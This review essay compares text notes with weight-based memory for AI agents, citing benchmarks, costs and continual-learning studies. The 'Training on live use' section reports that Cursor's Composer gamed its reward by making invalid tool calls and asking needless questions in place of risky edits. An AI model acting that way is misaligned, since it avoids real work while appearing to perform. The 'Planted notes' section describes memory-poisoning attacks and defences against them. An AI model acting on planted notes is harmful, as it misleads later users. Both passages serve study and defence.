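*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with ordinary retrieval from raw conversation history, using three benchmarks and three models. The memory systems beat a two-round search of the raw history in only nine of the 99 comparisons.

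| Test | Model | Raw history | Memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench, gain | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% (notepad) |
| Continual Learning Bench, gain | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% (notepad), 8.6% (ACE), 20.2% (Mem0) |
| LongMemEval-S, accuracy | Qwen3.6-27B | 81.4% | 58.8% to 79.4% |
| PersonaMem-v2, accuracy | Qwen3.6-27B | 48.7% | 38.7% to 50.2% |
| MINT-Eval, accuracy | Qwen3.6-27B | 33.1% | 18.6% to 33.3% |

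(In the first two rows, "raw history" means the full history in context. In the others, it means retrieval from that history.)

These results are evidence against notes more than against text, because the methods that did best also leave the weights unchanged but keep the original words. Neither study tested memory in weights, so the results don't show whether text or weights work better. Asawa and colleagues' tasks also had only tens of problems each, while an agent that works for months can't keep its whole history in context.

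A study by He and colleagues found that much of the damage happens when the system writes its notes. They traced a sample of facts into each system's notes and found that MemoryOS kept 98.4 percent of them intact, while Memory-R2 kept 72.6 percent. Facts that survived were often harder to find, because the system had scattered them across several notes or reworded them so they no longer resembled the question. *FlexA-Mem* (2026) likewise found that keyword search over the raw history was the strongest simple method for recalling facts, and that memories built on model-written text fell behind it when the agent could load only a few thousand tokens.

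Searching the original history alongside the notes recovers much of the loss. It raised the SimpleMem system's score on LongMemEval-S from 73.6 to 82.8 percent. But the operator then has to keep the original conversations, so deleting a note no longer deletes the fact it records.

Better-designed notes can beat standard retrieval on some tasks. *Panini* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) converts documents into linked pairs of questions and answers, and retrieves a short chain of them for each new question. It averaged 56.1 across several question-answering tests, compared with 50.5 for a standard search of the documents, and put 320 tokens in the context instead of 705. The researchers were testing their own system, and they used documents rather than conversations.

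Agents with text memory can already do a fair amount of professional work that builds on earlier tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave agents 120 series of five assignments, with later assignments building on earlier ones. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.67 percent of the assignments when allowed one revision after feedback, and it completed 28 of the series. The exam didn't include runs of the same agents with their memory wiped between series, so the scores don't show how much the retained notes helped.

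### Outdated and misplaced notes

Halfway through Asawa and colleagues' database task, a migration renames tables and changes formats. Agents commonly held on to early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. *STALE* (2026) tested this problem with 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly contradicts an old memory. Models didn't always act on an update, even when they recognised that the old memory was outdated, and they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old information. They had particular trouble with changes that should invalidate several other memories. For example, if another file says to send out the agenda on the 4th, the day before the staff meeting, that instruction becomes wrong when the meeting's date is corrected.

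GitHub (2026) deals with outdated notes by checking them just before use. Its programming assistant, Copilot, stores each note with references to the lines of code that support it. One note reads "API version must match between client SDK, server routes, and documentation", followed by three file locations and a reason for remembering it. GitHub tells the agent to look at the cited lines before relying on a note, and to store a correction if they contradict it. In GitHub's own trial, developers accepted 90 percent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had this memory, compared with 83 percent when it didn't. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) also links notes to their evidence, and reports that this reduces the harm memory can do to an agent's performance.

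A correct note can still hurt an agent's performance when it is used on the wrong kind of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired code and saved instructions for itself. When it could retrieve only instructions learned on the same kind of task, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of runs, an agent that used all its notes for every task did slightly worse than one that never updated its memory.

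### Planted notes

If an agent saves a false statement from a web page as a note, the error can reappear in every later conversation. An attacker who can influence what the agent saves can therefore affect people who never see the original page.

GitHub tested this by planting notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents found the contradictions and corrected the notes in every test case. This is encouraging, but such notes are fairly easy to expose, and a careful attacker might cite real lines that seem to support a false claim. Agents can also check notes about code against the code itself, but they usually have no such source for notes about a person's preferences. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) acknowledges that its software checks a note's references and structure but can't guarantee that the note is correct or complete.

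GitHub also limits new notes to those from work by people with permission to change the project, and agents can use those notes only within that project. Neither limit depends on the agent recognizing that a note is deliberately false.

### What a readable note leaves open

Someone who reads "Staff meeting: the 6th" knows what the agent has stored, but can't be sure that the agent will book the room for the 6th. In pilot tests for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had the correct fact in their context and failed to act on it between 45 and 53 percent of the time. How well a note works also depends on which model reads it. For many of the systems that He and colleagues tested, changing the model that reads the memory affected accuracy more than it did with retrieval from raw history. So an operator can move notes to a new model, but that model may use them differently.

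Notes may also become harder for people to read. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to write useful notes with a penalty for length, and admits that this could make the notes very dense. Letta expects future agents to use new languages and extreme compression that people can't understand. Such notes could still move between models and have a full version history, which is most of what Letta values in text. But they would be of little use to the safety researchers, whose case for text depends on people being able to read it.

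## The case for storing new memory in weights

An agent that depends on notes has to find and reread them for every task, and the model reading them never gets better with practice. People who want new memory stored in weights think this limits agents more than any flaw in the notes. Some of these people sell trained models, and others want to know how far AI could advance without human help.

### A model for every team

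Engram, which sells such systems, wants every team to have its own model. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, describe their approach in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview by one of their investors. They train a model on a team's documents and its conversations with AI agents, including people's feedback. The model should then know the company as well as an employee of several years, who can remember yesterday's work without searching for it. Engram's early partners are the workspace software company Notion, the legal AI company Harvey, and Microsoft, although AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes the Microsoft work as a pilot.

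The founders' main argument is that retrieval needs a query, so someone has to know what to look for. Lin gives the example of noticing a colleague's research and remembering a related project that nobody had asked about. Lin thinks such associations can happen only in weights. Biderman calls the approach "a RAG killer kind of thing", but expects models to keep retrieving some information.

A background process like OpenAI's dreaming could also look for connections between old conversations and save them as notes, without training them into the weights. Models can also have trouble recalling facts from their weights in reverse, a problem called the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on a law firm's files might know what each client does and still fail to name the client that makes lifts.

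The founders want to store only some knowledge in the weights. Biderman would write down a hotel room number but memorise the password to a home, and admits that nobody has worked out where to draw the line for a business. Facts that change constantly are hard to train into the weights, so a meeting date probably belongs in a note. Knowing which colleague should handle a problem is a better candidate for training.

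### Learning a new field

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a much larger kind of learning. He distinguishes information, which lets a system keep track of what is happening, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking. He argues that no collection of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert. Byrnes imagines sealing a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" off from the outside world for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks human geniuses would emerge with new sciences and philosophies, but language models with frozen weights would not, however long their contexts.

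Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers train a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because each sentence in the books connects concepts that the model lacks. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication, but a forward pass has only a fixed number of layers in which to work through such a chain. The model can write out its reasoning, but it must then interpret these notes with the same weights, so Byrnes counts them as extra pages of the textbook. A human student's brain, by contrast, has changed by the time she rereads her notes.

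A commenter replied that the KV cache can serve the same purpose as updated weights. If the model writes a good explanation of matrices, its early layers can turn that text into keys and values that represent the concept, and later tokens can build on them. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this, but suggested that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. This argument takes the view that attention and weight updates are one kind of memory and applies it to a whole field of study. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

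Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that the software company C3 AI has a proprietary type system that doesn't appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, the pass rate on an internal coding test was 11 percent. Agents and tools raised frontier models to about 60 percent, though each response took around two minutes. The low score fits Byrnes's account, but the higher one shows that frozen models can do fairly well on an unfamiliar system if they have tools. A new type system is also much more similar to older software than linear algebra is to the mathematics before it.

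Byrnes also doubts that a model could learn how to learn by imitating another learner. Suppose a transformer trains on the moves of a program gradually mastering the Atari game Breakout. Once its weights are frozen, the transformer would have to use only its activations to reproduce what a million weight updates did to the program. Byrnes accepts von Oswald and colleagues' finding that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates, but not that it could imitate millions.

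Byrnes doubts that language models can do open-ended learning by any method, but claims that if they could, their weights would have to keep changing. Byrnes regards that as dangerous and is not recommending Engram's product.

Samuel Knoche is more optimistic about existing techniques in his "overhang" argument. Models already have two superhuman memories. Their weights contain more facts than a person could learn in several lifetimes, and a context of 128,000 tokens can hold a 300-page book word for word. But nothing connects the two, so a model resembles a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones. If a technique such as Titans or Hope connected them, abilities could jump, because both memories are already in place. Knoche compares this to the faster progress that followed when reinforcement learning taught models to reason at length. Companies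 also pay senior engineers more than $200,000 a year, so a model that knew a company's code and history as well as they do could justify the cost of its own weights.

In this argument, the connection is the main missing piece. But the experiments on reversals and syllogisms suggest that information becomes less usable when ordinary training puts it into weights, so a working connection would have to do more than copy information into them. The largest Hope model trained from scratch also had only 1.3 billion weights. Knoche concedes that better notes and longer contexts might be enough, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

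### From a conversation to an adapter

A company that wants to train a model on its own work can follow five steps. First, software collects documents, conversations and signs of whether each answer was useful, such as a user undoing an edit.

The second step turns this material into training data. A model can write questions and answers about the documents, as it does for cartridges. Users' reactions can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Training can also target a specific mistake, as The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) describes. When the coding model Composer tried to use a tool it didn't have, its developers inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point in the context. They then used context distillation to make the reminder unnecessary.

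The third step is to train an adapter. Besides LoRA, Engram uses prefixes, which are trained vectors placed before the prompt. The fourth step is to test the adapter on tasks left out of training, ideally including some unrelated to the customer's work. At Thomson Reuters, according to Lorica, simple LoRA training improved performance on the target tasks but made other abilities worse. If the adapter passes, the server applies it to that team's requests, and collection starts again.

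RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* provides an open-source version of this loop for code completion. A programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the model trains on those decisions. The updated model goes into full use only if it has a higher acceptance rate than the old one in an A/B test, which gives some users the old version and others the new one.

Engram has since published results for a system that combines training with notes (*Learning in a world of notes*, 2026). An agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Haiku models first wrote notes about a collection of files. Engram then used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA adapter for a smaller open model, which answered questions using the notes and the original files. The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for cost.

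The three collections came from an invented law firm, an invented office-supplies business and Engram's own workspace. The law firm's collection contained about 100 million tokens of emails, memos and spreadsheets, and a typical task was to find the antitrust matters that regulators had cleared, along with the documents that proved it. Across the three collections, training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points over the same model with the same notes and an optimised prompt. The trained models did better than frontier models that had the notes. Training cost between 5 and 30 percent as much as building the notes.

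These are large gains, but they are weak evidence for storing a company's facts in weights. The trained model still beat the untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes containing those facts, so its advantage can't have depended much on the notes' exact contents. Engram attributes the advantage to general strategies the model learned for using the notes, such as which ones to read and when to check the original files.

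### What a cache and an adapter cost

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, shows how much memory an adapter can save. The model has 80 layers. For each token, every layer stores keys and values for eight attention heads, which are comparisons that run in parallel. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and at 16-bit precision a number takes two bytes. One token therefore adds

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

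to the KV cache, or about 0.33 megabytes. The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last is the bytes per number.

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 has 16 × (m + n) numbers. Each layer of Llama 3 70B has seven matrices: two of 8,192 by 8,192, two of 1,024 by 8,192, and three with sides of 28,672 and 8,192. An adapter for all seven has 2,588,672 numbers per layer, or about 207 million across the model's 80 layers.

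| What the operator stores | For 10,000 tokens of text | For 128,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | About 0.04 MB | About 0.5 MB |
| KV cache | 3.3 GB | 42 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 0.41 GB | 0.41 GB |
| Full copy of the trained model | 141 GB | 141 GB |

The adapter takes up as much memory as the cache for 1,264 tokens, or roughly two pages. The cache for 128,000 tokens is about a hundred times larger than the adapter.

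Engram's founders give larger figures. In the interview, Biderman said the KV cache for a single Wikipedia article, perhaps one about Taylor Swift, takes around 80 gigabytes. In Llama 3 70B, 80 gigabytes would hold about 244,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. Biderman also said the article was a few tens of kilobytes of text. At 40 kilobytes, it would have about 10,000 tokens and need 3.3 gigabytes. Llama 3 saves memory by having eight query heads share each key and value, but even without sharing, the cache would take only 26 gigabytes. With sharing, the 70,000-word contract in Engram's launch announcement would need about 30 gigabytes instead of more than 100. Storing such text in weights does save memory, but much less than these examples suggest.

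The adapter's file is smaller than the cache but may not hold the same information, because the cache has an entry for every token and the adapter has only what it learned in training. The adapter's size depends on its rank and the shape of the model, so it takes up 0.41 gigabytes whether it was trained on one sentence or a whole archive. For the shorter document, plain text is about 10,000 times smaller than the adapter, so notes are by far the cheapest to store. An adapter saves money when the model answers questions, because the server needn't process the text or keep its cache in expensive GPU memory.

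Whether the savings cover the cost of training depends on how many questions people ask. If training costs C, and an answer costs a without it and b with it, the operator breaks even after C / (a − b) answers. Suppose training costs $500 and saves five cents an answer. The operator would break even after 10,000 answers, which a team of 50 people who each ask 20 questions a day would reach in ten days. Engram reports that its trained models recover their training cost within days, compared with frontier models of similar accuracy.

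The saving is smaller if the server can reuse a cache for documents that many people ask about. Lin agrees that caching solves part of the problem.

### Training on live use

Cursor, a programming tool, has trained models on its users' reactions at a much larger scale. It began with Tab, its code-completion model. Tab ran more than 400 million times a day in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

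Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs automated tests to check whether anything has become worse, and releases the new checkpoint if the results are good. A cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best on data from the model being trained, rather than from an older checkpoint.

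The gains in A/B tests of Composer 1.5 were modest, but they came from real users doing their own work. The share of its edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent.

Live training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training software originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The developers fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

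The other problem was that Composer began asking clarifying questions in place of risky edits. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 30 percent chance of being kept then earns −0.4 on average, so training favours the question. Composer's rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the developers had not changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain when a model doesn't help. Their complaints protect only against failures that users notice and the reward reflects. The developers discovered the problem with the questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

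Cursor's experience shows that a company can retrain a popular model several times a day, but not that the model can remember information about a particular customer, because every user gets the same updates and the rewards are for useful behaviour. Cursor was exploring versions for individual organisations. One reason to specialise, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, is that weights have finite capacity, and a model that uses all of it for one job can be better at that job and cheaper to run.

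Newer companies sell retraining as a service. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. Its customers connect an open model to their own applications, and the platform retrains the model on feedback from use. Harvey uses it to teach models to analyse contracts, and Rogo uses it for valuing companies. Trajectory competes with Thinking Machines Lab, Prime Intellect and Applied Compute.

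### Serving many models and replacing them

A server saves time by handling requests from many users together, since it can read the weights from memory once for the whole group. It loses this advantage if every customer has a separate copy of the model. Adapters avoid most of this problem because, for an input x, the server calculates Wx for everyone with the shared weights and adds a different BAx for each customer. A hundred of the adapters in the table take up 41 gigabytes, slightly less than the cache for one prompt of 128,000 tokens.

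Personal models would be harder to justify. Adapters for a million people would take up about 414 terabytes, and most would be idle at any moment. One person also asks far fewer questions than a team, so the savings would take longer to offset the training. In the invented example above, that would take 500 days for someone who asked 20 questions a day.

By then the underlying model would probably be out of date, and the adapter would be of little use with a new one. Vercel, whose service gives developers access to many companies' models, estimates that a model's use falls by half about every six weeks (TechRadar, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, 2026). A company that changed models every six weeks would need to retrain its adapter almost nine times a year.

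Vercel's customers can often switch models easily, so the figure probably overstates how quickly a company with a trained adapter would move. Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 both used the open model Kimi K2.5, although by May 2026 Cursor was already working on a much larger replacement trained from scratch. Keeping an old model means missing the improvements in new ones. The choice of new models is also limited because Engram needs access to the weights, so it can work with a closed model only if the owner agrees to a partnership.

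If training pays for itself in days, a company can afford to repeat it on a new model every few months. But the company has to keep the documents, conversations and feedback it trained on, so the text remains the main copy of the memory, as Letta recommends. The documents can train any model, but the feedback will be less useful the second time because it concerns the old model's answers, and the new model will make different mistakes.

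## Whether writing to weights produces memory a model can use

A company that retrains its adapter every few months expects each new version to answer questions about what has happened since the last one. Researchers often test this by measuring the loss on a text before and after the model trains on it. That test is too easy, because a model can get better at predicting "The meeting moved to Thursday" and still answer "Monday" when someone asks what day the meeting is.

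### Why a lower loss is not enough

If training raises the probability of "Thursday" from 2 to 4 percent, the loss falls by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which would look like a clear success on a graph. But a model that picks the most likely word will output "Monday" if that word still has a probability of 30 percent.

The usual way of calculating the loss also helps the model by supplying the correct earlier tokens at every step. In a real answer, one wrong token can spoil everything after it. Loss on the next part of the same document is even harder to interpret, because the parts share a topic, names and a style, and a model can adjust to these without learning any particular fact. TTT-E2E, for example, kept its loss low while missing nearly every distant pass-key.

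In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this adjustment in a small model. They split 32 passages into three parts. One gradient step on the first part lowered the loss on the second part by 0.06. When they let updates accumulate over a stream of text, the loss on the second part fell by 0.38. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the accumulated updates, and little from the text the model had just read.

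### What would count as memory

Song and colleagues worry about what they call evidence migration, which is when someone cites a lower loss as proof that a model can remember things about its users. They sort the evidence into three levels:

- **S, for stream:** the model does better on text or tasks close to those it has just trained on.
- **B, for bridge:** information from the context has reached the model's internal state. For instance, the right answer has become likelier even with the text gone.
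- **D, for deployment:** something a user mentioned once changes what the model does later, when the original text is no longer available.

They screened 41 works available by April 2026 and coded 24 of them. Ten had evidence at the S level or on its border with B, including In-Place TTT, and eight were at the B level, including TTT-E2E. The remaining six reached D, but they are benchmarks for assistant memory and don't propose ways of updating a model, so no update method had D-level evidence. One author did all the coding, and eight papers were hard to place between S and B, though none of those came close to D. Many of the papers didn't claim to give an assistant a memory.

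To show that a model has learned a fact at the D level, researchers need to test recall, paraphrase, delay, locality and conflict. They should also compare the results with those from a text memory that holds the same information.

### The invented access codes

Song and colleagues ran these tests on access codes for made-up objects, such as "parvon-522" for "keldon-archive". They trained a LoRA adapter for one gradient step on a sentence containing the code, removed the sentence and asked the model for the code. They used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights.

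The loss fell in all three models, by 0.97 to 1.22 on the sentence and by 0.50 to 0.67 on the answer to a direct question. But each model got 0 of 48 direct questions right, and did no better on paraphrased or delayed ones. In the paper's examples, the smallest model answered "1234567890". For one code, the loss on the answer fell from 5.29 to 4.70. If these are averages per token, the probability of a typical token of the code rose from about 0.5 percent to 0.9 percent, still far too low for the model to output it.

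Two repeats with the smallest model gave the same result. That model also learned no preferences or procedures from a single step, with 0 of 24 correct on each type of question. However, even with the procedure in its context, it succeeded in only 4 to 14 of 24 cases, so some of these tasks were hard for it.

More training did produce recall in the smallest model, but at a high price:

| Test | A pass, if the fact were "The meeting moved to Thursday" | 1 step | 4 steps | 16 steps |
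|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Says Thursday when asked for the day | 0/48 | 0/48 | 35/48 |
| Paraphrase | Says Thursday when the question uses other words | 0/48 | 0/48 | 26/48 |
| Delay | Still says Thursday after unrelated turns | 0/48 | 0/48 | 35/48 |
| Locality | Gives the same answers as before to unrelated questions | 141/144 | 135/144 | 14/144 |
| Conflict | Says only Friday after a correction to Friday | 0/24 | – | – |

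After 16 steps, the model gave the right code for 72.9 percent of direct questions and 54.2 percent of paraphrased ones. But locality fell from 97.9 to 9.7 percent, meaning the model no longer answered most other questions as it had before.

In the conflict test, a later sentence corrected an earlier code. None of the three models gave the old or the new code in any of the 72 cases. This result is weak evidence about how weights handle corrections, because the models had never learned the first code well enough to repeat it.

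### The same facts as text

A text memory did much better. Keyword search found the right sentence for all 48 questions, despite three decoys for each fact, and the smallest model then answered all 48 correctly. For the corrections, the software replaced the old sentence with the new one, and the models gave only the new code in 68 of 72 cases. The other four answers, all from the smallest model, contained both codes, as in "revok-247, not lixume-235". Song and colleagues count that as a failure, although a person would probably accept it.

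The search was easy to defeat, though. When the researchers reworded the stored sentences and added decoys about a backup token for the same object, the search ranked a decoy first for all 48 questions. When the memory held both an old code and its correction, the search ranked the old code first in all 24 cases. A system that kept every note and read only the top result would have given its model the wrong information in all of these cases.

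Still, the right sentence was among the top three results in 47 of the 48 cases with decoys and in all 24 cases with an outdated code. A system that read all three results and compared their dates could have found the right one in most cases, whereas a failed weight update leaves no list of candidates to check.

### What one small update cannot show

One gradient step on one sentence is about the weakest training anyone would use. The recall scores of zero show that a lower loss doesn't guarantee recall, but they don't rule out storing such facts in weights, and the 16-step result suggests that it is possible. Song and colleagues call that result a stress test rather than a practical setting. They tried nothing between 4 and 16 steps at that adapter size, so they may have missed a setting with decent recall and less damage. A larger adapter trained for one or four steps also recalled nothing.

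The experiment also covers only LoRA, on one family of fairly small models. Random codes are probably harder to learn than ordinary facts, because the model's earlier training doesn't help with them. Most importantly, the model was trained only on the bare sentence, while the best results for weight memory come from teams that put much more work into the training data.

### Better training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training data. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage and writes a self-edit, which is a list of the passage's implications. It then trains a LoRA adapter on the list and answers questions without the passage. Using reinforcement learning, SEAL samples several self-edits for each passage and trains the model to write self-edits more like those that led to the best answers.

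They tested this on passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, using a model with seven billion weights. Without the passages, the model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5 percent, which fits the results for the access codes. Training on implications as well raised it to 39.7 percent before reinforcement learning and 47.0 percent after. Implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3 percent. When the model learned 200 passages together, SEAL scored 43.8 percent.

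SEAL was not designed to prevent forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. Training is also slow, because each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to test. Someone also has to supply questions for every passage. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) uses a similar loop, but penalizes forgetting and has the model choose which of its layers to update.

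Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) reported a stronger result in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Their method, SDFT, is a form of context distillation in which the teacher sees a worked answer or a source text. The student writes the answer itself and the teacher supplies better probabilities for each token, whereas in the usual version the student learns from text that the teacher wrote.

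The researchers taught a model with seven billion weights about natural disasters of 2025, using Wikipedia articles totaling about 200,000 tokens. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Every detail right | Indirect questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
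| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in context | 91% | 100% |

SDFT therefore did almost as well as reading the article. This was a demanding comparison, because a real search wouldn't always find the right article. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) reports that adapters trained on documents beat keyword retrieval, but it relies on single runs and a measure that favours a certain style of answer.

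These results show that weights can hold facts in a form that a model can use. But SDFT took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It also did worse on a science task when the model had only three billion weights, because the teacher has to be good at using its context. The student sometimes began answers with "Based on the text…", as the teacher did, even when there was no text. The model learned all the articles in one training run, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could still recall the facts after a year of further updates.

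### Why new learning damages old

For a layer whose inputs stay fixed, *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives an exact formula for catastrophic forgetting, the damage that new training does to old knowledge. If the new training changes the weights by Δ, the loss on the old task rises by

½ ΔᵀΣΔ

where Σ is the average of kkᵀ over the old task's inputs k. Changes in directions that those inputs never use do no harm.

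In the example of the two meetings, the old task has a single input, (1, 0), so only the first entry of Δ matters. Learning the staff meeting changed the weights by (1.92, 2.56). The formula gives ½ × 1.92², or 1.84, which equals the loss on the budget meeting when the layer returns 4.92 instead of 3. An update of (0, 4) would have made the weights (3, 4), which fit the staff meeting without raising the loss on the budget meeting.

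Interference can also appear when a model learns everything together. Long, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Internalized Experience*, trained a model with half a billion weights on the rules of small artificial worlds. It predicted the next state correctly 98.7 percent of the time when it had five types of action to learn, but only 47.7 percent of the time on the same questions when it had 20, although the rules those questions tested hadn't changed. The amount of training stayed the same, so the model practiced each rule less, which may explain part of the drop.

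### Replay and restricted updates

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes earlier training data with the new. Repeating the updates for both meetings, which lowered the budget answer from 4.92 to 3.25, was a simple form of replay. Replay works, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, point out that the amount of data to replay grows as the model learns more. Replay also has to preserve the results of several rounds of training, each with different data.

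Another remedy is to restrict which weights can change, for example by training only an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, as *ReasonCACHE* (2026) notes, but loses whatever the adapter learned. *WeAct* (2026) trains a separate adapter for each ability, so that updating one can't overwrite another, and has the agent switch between them as it works.

Lin and colleagues took a finer-grained approach. They replaced one feed-forward network in a model with 1.3 billion weights by a memory layer, a table of a million slots that each hold a key and a value. Each token reads only a few dozen slots at a time for each of four heads. The keys and values are ordinary trained weights, unlike those in a KV cache. For each batch of new text, the method updates the values in a few hundred slots that this text uses heavily and other text rarely uses. It ranks slot i by

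(c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)) × log((B + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

where c(i) is how often the new text uses the slot, B is a number of batches of general text (1,000 in the main experiments), and b(i) is how many of those batches use the slot. If they all do, the logarithm is zero and the slot scores nothing. This protects slots that may hold grammar or common knowledge.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each in a batch of paraphrases. With sparse updates, its answers scored above 0.7 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1. Full fine-tuning and LoRA could also exceed 0.7, but they made the model forget more of what it already knew. Its F1 score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning and 71 percent with LoRA, compared with 11 percent with sparse updates.

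This is the best evidence here that a model can learn facts in its weights with good locality. The main drawback is that the model needs memory layers, which most models don't have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and also reports minimal forgetting. Lin and colleagues concede that retrieval is the natural solution for such facts today. They hope their method will eventually help with skills such as coding, but they haven't tested that.

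### Training on the model's own outputs

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training examples come from. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed answers. When both reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier ability. They found that forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the new model and the original, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning uses answers the model already tends to give, so the model stays close to the original, while training on fixed answers from another source can move it much further away.

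To limit forgetting, a model has to train on outputs from a fairly recent version of itself. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that a model still forgot severely when it trained only on answers from its initial version, but forgot little or nothing when it trained on answers from a roughly current version.

SDFT uses the same principle without a reward. On a tool-use task, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. When a model learned three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each one as training on the next began. The model still lost some general ability with SDFT. *iSDFT* (2026) tries to reduce this loss by moving the student only part of the way towards the teacher.

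### Using context to protect weights

SDFT already uses in-context learning to reduce forgetting. Stephanie Chan proposed a more direct link in a 2026 ICML talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*. Chan argues that in-context learning lets a model identify its current task more accurately, so that weight updates can be better targeted. In the two-meeting example, this would be like using the context to make the two keys perpendicular, so that neither update could affect the other. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

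Experiments on much smaller networks offer some support. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) trained recurrent networks on a series of tasks. The networks kept their performance on earlier tasks when a second system inferred the current context and adjusted them to suit it. However, *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) shows that, with linear attention, earlier tasks in a prompt can also distort the answers to later ones, even though no weights change.

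### Twenty facts in a row

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of what a company would need. The researchers taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one at a time, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A test question might be whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

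When the model had trained repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, at the end it correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first 19 facts. When it had trained on 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46 percent. On a second set of facts, it scored 3 percent with repetition and 37 percent with varied examples.

How well a fact lasted depended on the training data for the facts that came after it, and hardly at all on its own training data. In a separate experiment with ten later facts, the model kept 8 to 9 percent accuracy on the original fact when the later ones were trained on repeated statements, and 44 to 48 percent when they were trained on varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues didn't control the size of the updates, so the varied examples may have helped partly by changing the weights less.

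Some of the remedies worked less well here than in other studies. Distillation on the student's own answers kept 27 to 31 percent, compared with 13 percent for distillation on the teacher's answers, but ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples kept much more. The teacher in this test was the model after earlier updates, so it may have passed on some of the damage from them. Pushing successive adapters towards right angles made no clear difference, perhaps because they already overlapped very little.

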